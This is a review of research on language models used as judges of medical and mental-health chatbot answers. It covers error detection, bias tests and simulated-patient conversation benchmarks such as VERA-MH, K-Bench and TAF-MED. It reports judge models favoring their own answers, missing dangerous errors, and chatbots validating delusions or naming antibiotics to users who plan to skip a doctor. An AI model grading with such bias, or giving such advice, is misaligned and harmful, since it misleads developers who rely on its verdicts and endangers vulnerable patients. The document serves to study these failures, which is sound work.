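The Oxford researchers used the MedHallu pairs to test whether more specific criteria help. Criteria that named the expected facts raised GPT-4.1's net detection on the hard errors from 28 points to 58, and Qwen3-14B's from −21 to 47. These gains are close to a best case, because the models that wrote the criteria had seen the research abstract behind the correct answer. When the researchers removed the criteria that checked facts, GPT-4.1's net detection fell to 32. Criteria written for each question but phrased in general terms did not help GPT-4.1. Its net detection over all 490 pairs was 34 points with them, compared with 59 with a single general list.

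The researchers also tried adding a criterion for each of their 13 error types. With these criteria, GPT-4.1 as the judge caught 86% of the cases of needless emergency advice and 62% of the wrong treatments, with hardly any false alarms on the original answers. It caught only 31% of wrong doses, 17% of wrong thresholds and 2% of omissions. Prompting a judge model to look for a wrong dose is evidently not enough if the model lacks the correct dose or doesn't check the answer against it.

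The criterion for invented evidence had the highest detection rate, 91%, but this was misleading because GPT-4.1 also flagged most of the real studies it was tested on. When the researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, GPT-4.1 still labeled 29 of them fabricated, often because it treated their dates as being in the future. It also rejected eight of ten real studies from before 2024.

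Looking up the facts is a more promising approach. GPT-4.1 split each answer into about 32 claims, searched Google for each one, and judged whether the results supported it. The researchers tested this on 380 pairs of original and altered answers that the HealthBench checklists had scored equally. The system flagged the planted error in about 78% of the altered answers, but it also flagged the original wording in 55% of the unaltered ones. The difference was about 22 percentage points overall and about 28 for wrong doses. Some of the flags on original answers may have been correct, since nobody had checked o3's answers for errors. Searching a trusted medical collection instead of the open web might reduce false alarms, but the researchers could not afford to test this.

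Medical training did not make judge models more reliable. In Ghafouri's study, MedGemma missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while Gemma 3, a general-purpose model of the same size, missed none. Combining all six judge models raised net detection only slightly, from 81 points for the best single model to 85, because the models tended to miss the same errors. On the HealthBench checklists, a majority vote of three judge models did slightly worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone.

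Ghafouri got the best result by combining the judge models with the rule-based program, which together caught 97% of the planted errors. The judge models caught every wrong code, which the program always missed. The program caught every skipped lab check and every decision that ignored a lab result. The errors that both missed were all misreported values. The program raised no false alarms on the correct runs, but only because Ghafouri had used it to select those runs.

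Rules that check for excessive doses are easy to apply to a health record, where the drug, dose and unit each have their own field. A chatbot's answer is ordinary text, so developers would first need software to extract each drug and dose. A simple rule could then compare the daily total with the maximum and flag 2,000 mg of acetaminophen four times a day, even if no physician had put that dose on the checklist.

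## Tests for systematic bias: order, authorship, length, language and caution

Planted-error tests change a fact that should affect the verdict, whereas bias tests change something that should make no difference.

Order is the easiest feature to test. Suppose one answer tells the woman on warfarin to take ibuprofen and another suggests acetaminophen. Researchers show the judge model both answers, then swap them and ask again. If it picks whichever answer comes first both times, its choice depended on position. Some verdicts also change when researchers rerun the same input, so they need a few repeats for comparison. Random changes favor each position about equally often, whereas a preference for the first position shifts verdicts toward it.

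Authorship is harder to isolate, because a different author would have written a different answer. Researchers therefore keep the answer and change the judge. They compare the score a model gives its own answer with the scores that people or other models give the same answer. A lenient judge will look biased in this comparison because it scores everything higher, so the same gap on other models' answers has to be subtracted:

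self-preference = gap on the judge's own answers − gap on other models' answers

If a judge model scores its own answers 0.5 points higher than doctors do, and all other answers 0.4 points higher, only 0.1 points of the 0.5 is self-preference.

Researchers can test for length bias by padding an answer or by comparing longer and shorter answers to the same question. They can test for language bias by translating an exchange and having the same judge grade both versions.

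### The German audit

The broadest set of bias tests on clinical text comes from a German university hospital. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) compared six judge models with clinical experts. All six were open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers. The researchers left out closed models because European data protection law restricts sending patient data to outside companies. The four datasets contain documents rather than chats, although one consists of letters to patients.

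| Texts | What the experts did | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Scored seven criteria in steps | 105 summaries |
| Summaries of nursing records | Scored eight criteria in steps and answered two yes-or-no questions | 97 summaries |
| Discharge summaries, one by a person and one by a model | Chose the better one on five criteria | 35 pairs |
| Letters explaining a tumor board's advice to patients | Marked clinical errors | 710 sections |

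When the researchers swapped the order of the discharge summaries, the judge models reversed their verdicts on 17% to 34% of pairs. MedGemma, Google's medical model, was the least stable. All six judges switched to the model-written summary more often than to the human-written one. MedGemma switched to the model-written summary on 32% of pairs and to the human-written one on 2%.

Pakull and colleagues interpret this drift as a preference for model-written text, but the order of the summaries may explain more of it. Every judge was also less accurate when the human summary came second, and MedGemma's accuracy fell from 54% to 30%. A judge that tended to pick the first text would pick the model's summary more often when the human one came second, which would produce the same pattern.

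Total votes over both orders are better evidence about authorship. The experts favored the human-written summary in 84.6% of their verdicts and the model-written one in 7.4%, and called the rest ties. The judge model gpt-oss-120b, which was hardly affected by order, favored the human-written summary in 66.3% and the model-written one in 33.7%. Its much higher rate of choosing model-written text could reflect a bias toward such text, but it could also come from frequent guessing, which moves the votes toward an even split.

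### What would have changed without the experts

Pakull and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if a judge model had replaced the experts. For each type of task, they used a judge that had done well on it, so the results may be somewhat better than a hospital would get on new documents.

On the two sets of summaries, gpt-oss-120b's scores differed from the experts' in 57.2% of cases, and most of the differences were systematic. It scored the report summaries 1.31 points too high for succinctness and 0.66 points too high for accuracy, and it scored the nursing summaries about a point too low for thoroughness. A developer who relied on these scores might make the summaries longer when the experts wanted them shorter. The usual agreement statistic, Gwet's AC2, did little to reveal this bias, ranging from 0.62 to 0.87 on these two datasets across all the judges and instructions.

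On the discharge summaries, gpt-oss-120b named a different winner from the experts in 41.7% of verdicts. If it had chosen at random, picking the human text 66.3% of the time, it would have differed from them in about 41%, so its choices matched the experts' no better than chance. The estimate is rough because there were only 35 pairs, and the 95% interval runs from 27% to 58%.

The best judge for the patient letters, Qwen3-235B, missed 10.2% of the major and critical errors that the oncologists had marked. That is fairly good for a first screening, but this version also raised many false alarms. MedGemma, given the same detailed rules, missed 87% of the errors. The version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before answering missed 38%, so extra reasoning led it to catch fewer errors.

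Detailed rules made all the judge models' scores on the summaries less accurate, whereas scoring guidelines nearly halved the error in the project that Genovese and colleagues described. Graded examples usually helped with scores and pairwise choices. No set of instructions improved any model on all three types of task.

The audit can't show whether German itself caused any of these problems, because nobody tested the same documents in English. It also provides little evidence about the strongest closed models, or about how any judge would handle a conversation.

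### Replies to patients' messages

In a Mayo Clinic study, *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, Hao, Holmes and colleagues (2026) compared the replies a care team had sent to 157 messages from men with prostate cancer with a chatbot's replies to the same messages. The chatbot was based on GPT-4 and had access to the patients' records. Three clinicians graded all 314 replies without being told which came from the chatbot, and two senior clinicians reviewed the largest disagreements.

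The clinicians rated the care team higher for completeness, correctness and clarity, and the chatbot higher for empathy. They also marked more of the chatbot's replies as needing major edits or as unusable. Hao and colleagues report that all four judge models, using the same criteria, scored the chatbot higher on every criterion.

| Judge model | Chatbot's average score (out of 20) | Care team's average score (out of 20) |
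|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.70 | 15.83 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.05 | 13.14 |
| Llama 3.1 | 15.50 | 13.57 |

The fourth judge was GPT-4, the model behind the chatbot. Its result is unclear because the published averages (17.7 for the chatbot and 19.45 for the care team) contradict the paper's text.

Hao and colleagues suspect that the judge models recognized and favored their own kind of writing, but the scores fit a general preference for model-written text better. The gap was about 1.9 points for GPT-4o and for the Google and Meta models, and GPT-4o's should have been larger if it favored OpenAI's text in particular. Length can't explain the gaps, since the chatbot's replies averaged 135 words and the care team's 132.

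The clinicians were not a neutral standard either, because they worked in the same specialty as the care team, had helped to write the criteria, and may have recognized a colleague's style. In Rwanda, too, doctors showed the strongest preference for their own kind. But the judge models in the Mayo study also agreed poorly with one another about individual replies. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several raters, was 0.10 for correctness, compared with 0.81 for the clinicians. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

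### MedQADE: ten physicians and nine judges

MedQADE, a German test of medical knowledge, has far more human verdicts. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) took 3,800 fill-in-the-blank questions from flashcards that German medical students use. Five language models answered each question, usually with a word or a short term. Ten physicians marked the answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge. All ten graded 200 of the questions. Two graded each of the others, and the tenth physician added a vote if those two did not reach a majority. Nine judge models then did the same task. Both the physicians and the judge models could see the flashcard's answer.

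On the 200 shared questions, each physician's agreement with the majority of the other nine averaged a kappa of 0.709. The best judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the majority of all ten. GPT-5.4 Mini was next at 0.616, and Gemma 3 4B was the weakest at 0.327. These are good results for the best judge, but a flashcard answer is much easier to grade than a page of advice.

Five of the judges had also written answers. The researchers compared each judge's verdicts on its own answers with verdicts on the same answers by judges from other model families. Four of the five approved their own answers more often than these outside judges did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points, while Qwen3-4B approved its own 4.4 points less often. In five of six comparisons, judges also approved answers by a different model from their own family more often than outside judges did, by 4.0 to 11.5 points.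 In the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite approved answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash 6.2 points less often than outside judges did.

Comparing verdicts on the same answer rules out better writing as an explanation, but not leniency, because Philipp and colleagues did not subtract the gap on other models' answers. A judge whose approval rate was 10 points higher for every model's answers would appear to favor itself by 10 points. A much better test of self-preference would compare how often each judge wrongly approved its own answers with how often it wrongly approved those of others. The data could support this test, since the physicians reached a verdict on 98% of the answers.

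### Judges that never abstain

The physicians abstained more often as the questions became harder. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest, though some abstained far more often than others. The judge models could also abstain, but seven of the nine did so on at most 0.51% of answers. The two that agreed most with the physicians, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, did not abstain once in 19,000 answers.

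The two smallest models abstained most, on 4% to 6% of answers, but they did not abstain more on harder questions. Qwen3-4B abstained slightly more on the easiest questions than on the hardest. Only GPT-5 Nano abstained more as difficulty increased, as the physicians did, and even on the hardest questions it abstained on just 1.4% of answers.

Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the physicians' majority on about 12% of the shared answers, and none of its verdicts came with a warning, so a hospital could not have used abstentions to decide which verdicts a doctor should check. A low abstention rate is not a fault in itself, because a judge model that knows the subject has less reason to abstain. The instructions may partly explain the lack of warnings, since they allowed abstention only for a lack of medical expertise. A model might respond differently if developers told it to abstain whenever it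 was less than 90% sure, but they would then have to test whether it abstained in the cases it would otherwise have got wrong.

### Do judge models favor their own answers?

The strongest evidence of self-preference in medicine comes from a Stanford study of recent models. For *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions that American physicians had asked a medical search tool. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question from best to worst, without seeing who had written them. The main measure was:

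rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

Rankings remove differences in leniency, because every judge has the same eight places to assign. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7.

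The measure slightly overstates the bias because a judge that moves its own answer up by one place also pushes the other seven down by an average of one-seventh of a place. If all eight judges were equally biased, a measured bias of 1.22 would mean that each moved its own answer up by about 1.07 places.

Ansari and colleagues ruled out several explanations for the bias. Correcting for the order of the answers did not change the result, and without the grading criteria the bias was 1.26 places. On a subset of 200 questions, telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, so hiding authorship does not prevent it. The judges may be responding to familiar wording, or to a shared idea of what a good answer contains. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was about half as large.

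Other studies have found less self-preference, or none:

| Study | What the judge's verdicts were compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ansari and colleagues | Other judges' rankings of the same answers | All eight judges favored their own |
| Philipp and colleagues | Verdicts from judges in other families | Four of five favored their own |
| Pombal and colleagues, HealthBench | Majority of five judge models | Six of twelve favored their own |
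| Williams and colleagues | No outside verdicts, but doctors' own-group preference for comparison | Two of four clearly favored their family, one disfavored it |
| Rouillard and colleagues | Scores from specialist panels | No self-preference found |

The third row comes from Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They measured how often a judge marked a failed criterion as met, both in its own answers and in those of unrelated models. On HealthBench, GPT-5 was about 1.5 times as likely to make this mistake on its own answers, which raised its score by about 4 points compared with the score from a jury. The largest distortion for any model was 10 points. Llama 4 Maverick graded its own answers more harshly than those of other models. These figures probably understate the bias, because some of the judges also voted in the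 jury that set the standard.

Some of the conflict comes from the choice of measure. In the Stanford study, GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.2 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. Raw scores alone would have made Terra look biased against its own answers, but it seems to score harshly in general and less harshly when grading itself.

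Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference when judges compared two answers than when they scored one answer or applied a checklist. The experts' diagnosis may also have reduced self-preference in the South African study.

### Preference, quality or a shared mistake

None of the medical studies fully separates self-preference from real differences in quality. The Stanford team compared judges' scores on the same answers, but physicians have not finished grading those answers. If the physicians' grades match the scores GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own answers, then the other seven judges scored those answers inaccurately. The agreement among those seven models is weak evidence against this possibility, since they may share preferences that physicians don't.

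*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) used tasks with a definite right answer to distinguish a model's justified preference for its own answers from a harmful one. Pombal and colleagues did something similar with computer programs, which can be run to see whether they work. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failed code as failed code from unrelated models. The ratio is so large partly because GPT-5 rarely made this mistake with other models' code.

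Even when a model wrongly favors its own answer, the cause may not be bias toward its own work. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a model may judge badly on the same questions it answers badly. If a chatbot fails to warn that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, the same model, used as a judge, will probably approve that advice no matter who wrote it. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could have the model grade another model's answer containing the same mistake.

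The woman with the sore knee is in danger whether the judge lacks the relevant fact or favors its own style, but the remedies differ. A checklist that mentions bleeding would help in the first case but might help less in the second, especially on matters of opinion. On HealthBench, self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for those about accuracy.

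### Length, language and repeated runs

In the Stanford study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after adjustment for the question, the judge and the model that wrote it. This result doesn't show whether the extra text was useful.

*The Unreliable Judges*, which compared six judge models with 71 human experts, describes a better test for length bias. The researchers paired answers with the wrong questions, so that no answer could be helpful, and the judge models still gave high scores to the long answers but not the short ones. The researchers also altered the models' internal activity and concluded that wordiness was a major cause of the judges' preference for AI answers. The human experts' scores did not correlate with length. The bias varies between judges, and in Rwanda GPT-5 favored long answers no more than the doctors did.

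Language is the least well tested of these biases. The Rwandan study found that most judges' scores were further from the doctors' in Kinyarwanda, but it used different questions for the two languages, which could account for some of the difference. *Who Judges the Judge?*, by Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues, found that judges' verdicts on French medical answers depended on which model had written the answer. Showing an effect of language would require a comparison with the same answers in English.

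A judge can also make a chatbot appear biased. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, generated mental health questions that differed in the patient's gender, race and writing style. Three small judge models recorded whether each chatbot answer advised a visit to a medical service, among other things. Agreement between the judges was low, with an average kappa of 0.118. One judge's labels showed that a chatbot recommended visits more often to patients who gave few details, while another's labels for the same answers showed the reverse. Both results were statistically significant, so a researcher who used only one of these judges would have had no reason to doubt its result.

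Repeating a run measures randomness, not bias. In the German audit, a judge's verdict on whether a section of a letter contained an error differed between runs about 7% to 10% of the time. Developers can set a model to give the same output every time, but *Rating Roulette* (2025), a study of general text, found that this lowered agreement with human raters. Averaging several runs is probably better, because the average shows when a verdict was close.

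### What the usual remedies remove

Judging each pair in both orders and combining the verdicts cancels a steady preference for the first position, because each answer appears there once. If the verdicts conflict, the usual rule is to call a tie. With MedGemma in the German audit, that would have turned 34% of the comparisons into ties. Swapping the order doesn't reveal which answer was better, and it has no effect on a preference for long or model-written answers.

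Using a jury of several models reduces self-preference. If GPT-5.6 Sol were one of three equally weighted judges and the other two were neutral, its 2.94-place bias toward its own answers would shrink to about one place. Pombal and colleagues likewise found that a jury of five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. Developers can also leave out any judge from the same family as the chatbot under test. But if they are comparing several chatbots, a different jury will then score each one, and they will have to correct for differences in leniency.

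A jury would not have helped in the Mayo study, because models from three companies favored the chatbot by almost the same amount. Juries didn't improve accuracy much in the German studies either. The best five-model jury on MedQADE had a kappa of 0.695, against 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone, and Pakull and colleagues found no clear benefit from their jury of three.

A length penalty, such as the one in HealthBench Professional, changes the final score but not the judge's verdicts, so a judge that favors padded replies will still miss the same errors. It also can't correct a preference for a particular style. In the Mayo study, the chatbot's replies were only three words longer than the care team's, so a penalty would have made almost no difference.

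Disagreement within a jury can partly make up for the lack of abstentions. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference fell when they removed criteria on which judges often disagreed. A hospital could have a doctor review the verdicts on such criteria instead of discarding them.

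## Evaluating whole conversations, with suicide risk as the main test case

In a conversation, a chatbot has to ask questions as well as answer them. If the woman with the sore knee doesn't mention warfarin, a good chatbot asks what medicines she takes before it suggests a painkiller. Asking matters even more with suicide risk, because many people hint at suicidal thoughts without stating them. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tests 125 chatbot setups in simulated conversations about suicide, self-harm, substance misuse and domestic violence. The setups averaged 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgment but only 79.9 for exploring the risk, and the worst scored 22.1.

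Harm can also build up over several turns. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play 30 types of vulnerable user in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. The chatbots' behavior became more concerning as the conversations went on, most steeply when the simulated user had mania or psychosis. Some of the harm came from behavior that is usually helpful. For example, agreeing with a user's feelings can be supportive, but it may strengthen a user's delusion a little more each time.

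Researchers usually have another language model play the patient, because someone has to answer the chatbot's questions. This simulated patient is a second source of error. If it reveals a suicide plan in its first message, the chatbot can pass the test without asking about one. Clinicians and a judge model who read the transcript may all agree that the chatbot did well, but their agreement doesn't show that a real patient would have been so open.

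### The VERA-MH validation

The mental health company Spring Health built VERA-MH, a free test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, compared the test's automated verdicts with clinicians'. They used ten user profiles that varied in suicide risk, from none to immediate, and in how much the user tended to disclose (a little, a moderate amount or a lot). GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 each played all ten users with each of three chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro), producing 90 conversations of up to 20 turns or 4,000 words.

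Six clinicians with 8 to 21 years of experience graded the conversations. A psychologist and two counselors or therapists rated each one independently, without knowing which chatbot had taken part. They filled in a 30-item form that covers five criteria: whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it directly, guides the user to human help, is supportive, and respects the limits of an AI. On each criterion, the chatbot's worst fault determines the rating, which can be "best practice", less than ideal but unlikely to hurt anyone, "high potential for harm" or not relevant. Unlike under HealthBench's points system, good behavior therefore can't offset a dangerous omission on the same criterion. Four judge models then filled in the same form.

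The clinicians' ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77. Agreement between the judge models and the clinicians' consensus was 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.78 for GPT-5.2, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A consensus is easier to match than a single clinician's ratings, but alpha was still 0.76 when Bentley and colleagues counted GPT-4o as one more rater alongside the clinicians. GPT-4o was therefore about as consistent with the clinicians as they were with one another. The judges' ratings were also consistent across five runs, with an alpha of 0.92 to 0.98.

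Recall was less impressive. Of the clinicians' 106 consensus ratings of "high potential for harm", Sonnet 4.5 identified 82 and GPT-5.2 identified 90. Sonnet had the highest alpha of the four judges but the lowest recall, so a developer who chose a judge by overall agreement would have picked the one that missed the most of these ratings. However, the eight-rating difference between Sonnet and GPT-5.2 could be due to chance.

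The full counts from Bentley and colleagues don't support their suggestion that the judge, GPT-4o, erred on the side of caution. Compared with individual clinicians, it missed a high potential for harm 61 times and wrongly reported one 53 times. They based the suggestion on the most common disagreement, in which GPT-4o reported a high potential for harm and the clinician reported best practice.

### Results by item

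The table shows how often the clinicians and GPT-4o, as the judge, saw a high potential for harm on each criterion.

| Criterion | Clinicians (270 ratings each) | GPT-4o (90 ratings each) |
|---|---|---|
| Detects possible risk | 1.5% | 0% |
| Asks about the risk | 53.7% | 50.0% |
| Guides the user to human help | 49.6% | 55.6% |
| Is supportive | 0.7% | 0% |
| Respects the limits of an AI | 13.7% | 3.3% |

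The chatbots nearly always noticed the risk, but about half the time they failed to ask whether the user was suicidal or in danger. GPT-4o found this failure about as often as the clinicians did. It was much less likely than they were to fault a chatbot for exceeding the limits of an AI, mainly because clinicians objected to a chatbot diagnosing the user in 27 of their 270 ratings, and GPT-4o objected to this in only one of its 90. The overall alpha barely reflects this gap.

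Clinicians and GPT-4o also gave different reasons for bad ratings. On guidance to human help, clinicians most often marked the chatbot down for not giving a valid 24-hour crisis contact. GPT-4o most often marked it down for not both offering mental health resources and encouraging the user to turn to someone they trusted. These reasons are only a rough guide, because the form skips some items once a rater has found a serious fault.

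Agreement also varied with the chatbot and the simulated user. With GPT-4o as the judge, alpha with the consensus was 0.92 for conversations in which GPT-4o was also the chatbot, but 0.71 for those with Gemini 3. Self-preference probably doesn't explain the difference, since the other judges showed a similar pattern and the clinicians also agreed with one another most about GPT-4o. In their practice ratings, the clinicians had been less consistent about chatbots that gave longer, more complicated replies. Agreement was also higher when the simulated user was at imminent risk or spoke openly, so the judge was less reliable in conversations where risk is harder to recognize. Each of these comparisons is based on a small number of conversations.

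All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that built the test. They trained together on the form and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that sharing an employer may have made the clinicians agree more than outsiders would. Even so, two clinicians gave different ratings about a quarter of the time, and the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

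### Judges in two other conversation tests

K-Bench reports even closer agreement. Its judge, GPT-4o, matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items in 151 conversations, while pairs of clinicians matched on 89.4%. These are raw percentages, which easy items inflate. For example, the judge matched the consensus on every item about clinical judgment, but an evaluator that always gave full marks would probably have come close, because the chatbots score so well on those items. On the four-level rating of suicide risk severity, the judge matched the consensus 77.5% of the time, and clinicians matched one another 65.7%. Vowels and colleagues also seem to have tuned the judge's instructions on some of the same 151 conversations, so these figures may be too favorable.

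Agreement was much weaker in the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, whose judge rated how concerning each reply was from 1 to 10. In 488 ratings by 27 clinicians, the correlation was 0.49 between a clinician and the judge and 0.41 between two clinicians. The difference from VERA-MH fits the pattern in which judges do better with a detailed form than with a general scale, though the two studies aren't directly comparable.

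### TAF-MED: 12,000 responses to scripted patients

Researchers can write the user's messages in advance instead of simulating a patient. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) used 500 scripts of three messages each. In the first message, the user describes a serious illness, such as a dental abscess with a swollen face, asks which medicine to take and says they plan to take it without seeing a doctor. In the next two, the user seeks the same information less directly, for instance by asking what a doctor would give another patient. Every chatbot receives the same messages, which makes comparisons fairer. But a scripted user can't answer questions, so the test shows whether a chatbot keeps refusing, not whether it can find out what is wrong.

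Eight chatbots answered all the scripts, producing 4,000 conversations and 12,000 responses. GPT-4o read each response with the conversation up to that point and labeled the response safe, unsafe or "leaky" if it revealed relevant information about medicines but nothing the user could act on. By these labels, 26.4% of first responses were unsafe, and 71.6% of conversations contained at least one unsafe response.

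Two physicians independently labeled a random sample of 400 conversations, without seeing the judge's labels, and then settled their disagreements. Before settling them, they agreed on 92.2% of the 1,200 responses (kappa 0.858). The judge agreed with their final labels on 94.3% of them (kappa 0.895).

| Physicians' final label | Judge: safe | Judge: leaky | Judge: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (570) | 565 | 3 | 2 |
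| Leaky (48) | 5 | 35 | 8 |
| Unsafe (582) | 17 | 34 | 531 |

The judge raised few false alarms but missed 51 of the 582 unsafe responses, and it labeled most of those 51 "leaky," the middle category. Fewer than half of its leaky labels were correct. It labeled as safe one response in which the chatbot declined to choose an antibiotic for an infant and then listed several. The physicians also had trouble with the leaky category, which was involved in 73% of their disagreements.

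A verdict on a whole conversation depends on several labels, so one mistake can change it. The judge found an unsafe response in 264 of the 400 conversations, and the physicians found one in 282. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to all 4,000 conversations raises the share with an unsafe response from 71.6% to about 77%. The judge agreed with the physicians less often when a chatbot gave its first unsafe response late in the conversation. All three labels matched in only seven of the 11 conversations the physicians labeled safe-safe-unsafe, and in one of the four they labeled safe-leaky-unsafe.

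The ranking of the chatbots hardly changed when Jamil and Schmitt used the physicians' labels instead of the judge's (Spearman's ρ of 0.976). But the judge missed more unsafe conversations for some chatbots than for others. Of the 50 conversations with DeepSeek v4 Pro, the judge labeled 41 unsafe and the physicians labeled 46. Of the 50 with Llama 4 Maverick, both labeled 42 unsafe.

The physicians and the judge followed the same rule, that naming the usual antibiotic is unsafe no matter how strongly the chatbot urges the user to get help. Claude Opus 4.6 broke this rule when it listed antibiotics for a spreading tooth infection, even though it also told the user to go to the emergency room. Some doctors might find that reply acceptable, and agreement between the physicians and the judge doesn't show whether the rule is right.

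### Counseling answers that experts call unsafe

Early judge models were lenient about mental health answers. In *Building Trust in Mental Health Chatbots*, Park, Abbasian and colleagues (2024) put 100 questions to a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. Five experts gave its answers an average score of 6.67 out of 10, while four judge models without guidelines gave averages between 8.6 and 9.8. Guidelines and ideal answers brought three of the judges closer to the experts, but the smallest average error was still 1.43 points, about the same as giving every answer a 6.67.

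Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *CounselBench*, ran a much larger comparison using 100 questions from a public counseling forum. They collected four answers to each question, from GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a human therapist. They recruited 100 mental health professionals, and five graded each answer. Most of the nine judge models scored the answers higher than the professionals did. All nine gave every source of answers the best possible rating for toxicity, even though the professionals had flagged some text as harmful or inappropriate. When asked to identify problem sentences, most judge models found none of the toxic or factually wrong ones that at least two professionals had marked.

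Another of the study's findings is less convincing because it depends on a near tie. Li, Yao and colleagues stress that every judge ranked Gemini above GPT-4, whereas the professionals ranked GPT-4 higher. But the professionals' average scores for the two models were 3.26 and 3.28 out of 5.

In a second experiment, ten of the professionals wrote 120 questions designed to provoke particular faults, such as recommending a specific drug or sounding judgmental. Other practitioners found the intended fault in about 26% of the 1,080 answers from nine chatbots. Eight judge models checked for the same faults, using a definition and an example of each. The best F1 was 0.50, while flagging every answer would have scored about 0.42. The highest accuracy was 74%, no better than flagging nothing.

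Some of these faults are more dangerous than others. The professionals counted suggestions of therapy techniques, including mindfulness, as unauthorized medical advice, because they think such techniques need to be tailored and supervised. A judge that accepts such a suggestion may be applying a looser standard, but that doesn't account for the false statements and harmful language that the judges also missed.

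Narrow criteria seem to improve agreement with human raters. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, the study of replies to users with psychosis, judge models answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply validated a delusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro's kappa with the human consensus was 0.75, close to the 0.80 between the two human raters, and a jury of three models did no better (0.74). The researchers attribute the poor agreement in Park's study to its ten-point scale and broad criteria. Their own test, though, covered only 64 replies, each to a single message.

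Empathy may be especially hard to score. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) had judge models and three experts with psychiatric training rate responses in the same 1,000 conversations. *aipsy-judge* (2026) reports that those judges scored empathy higher than the experts did, and were better at ranking responses than at matching the experts' scores. It found a similar weakness in its own tests. Comparing judges with one another won't expose a leniency they share. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had judges from three companies score 20 models on 610 mental health conversations. The judges ranked the models almost identically (Kendall's tau of at least 0.92), but clinicians might still have ranked them differently.

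### How realistic are simulated patients?

The clinicians in the VERA-MH study also rated the simulated users. On a scale from 1 to 5, the users averaged 3.43 for how realistically they presented a mental health problem but only 2.89 for how they communicated. Raters said the users tended to repeat themselves. The developers have since given the simulated users a memory of what they have already said, which seems to help. The 27 clinicians in the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues gave higher ratings, averaging 4.15, and called only 1% of exchanges clearly artificial. However, they rated individual exchanges, and repetition is easier to notice over a whole conversation.

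A simulated patient can sound natural and still reveal too much or too little. In VERA-MH, clinicians' ratings of how open a user was matched the user's profile only 36.5% of the time, about what guessing among three levels would achieve. Their ratings of suicide risk matched 71.6% of the time, and when they didn't, the clinicians nearly always saw less risk than the profile specified. A chatbot that passed with "low disclosure" users therefore may not be able to draw out a reluctant patient. The judge agreed with the clinicians about as often for unrealistic users as for realistic ones, so its agreement rate couldn't be used to detect such problems.

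Other researchers report similar faults. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) names oversharing and too little variety as the most common problems with simulated patients. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) adds that unconstrained simulated patients often behave inconsistently or fail to resist help believably. Oversharing and ready cooperation make a test easier, because the chatbot doesn't have to ask a second time or deal with a patient who refuses to call a crisis line.

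Vowels and colleagues compared the wording of simulated patients with that of real users in 50 spoken conversations with a mental health chatbot, and found substantial overlap. But the original studies had excluded at-risk users, so the comparison can't show whether K-Bench's simulated patients disclose suicidal thoughts as real people do.

*The Average Patient* (2026) gave simulated psychiatric patients standard questionnaires, such as the PHQ-9 for depression, and compared their answers with those of real people who had the same total score. The simulated patients' answers to individual questions differed from the real people's in ways the total scores did not show. A clinician who reads one plausible transcript at a time is unlikely to notice such a pattern.

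Some researchers now grade the simulated patient separately. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) includes a form for this, with items on whether the patient sounds like a patient rather than a clinician and reveals information at a believable pace. Using a judge model for this grading is risky. In *PatientAct* (2026), human raters and GPT-5.4 used the same guidelines to grade 160 conversations with simulated therapy clients, but their rankings differed. GPT-4o had played the clients, and the researchers suspect that GPT-5.4 favored the writing style of its own model family.

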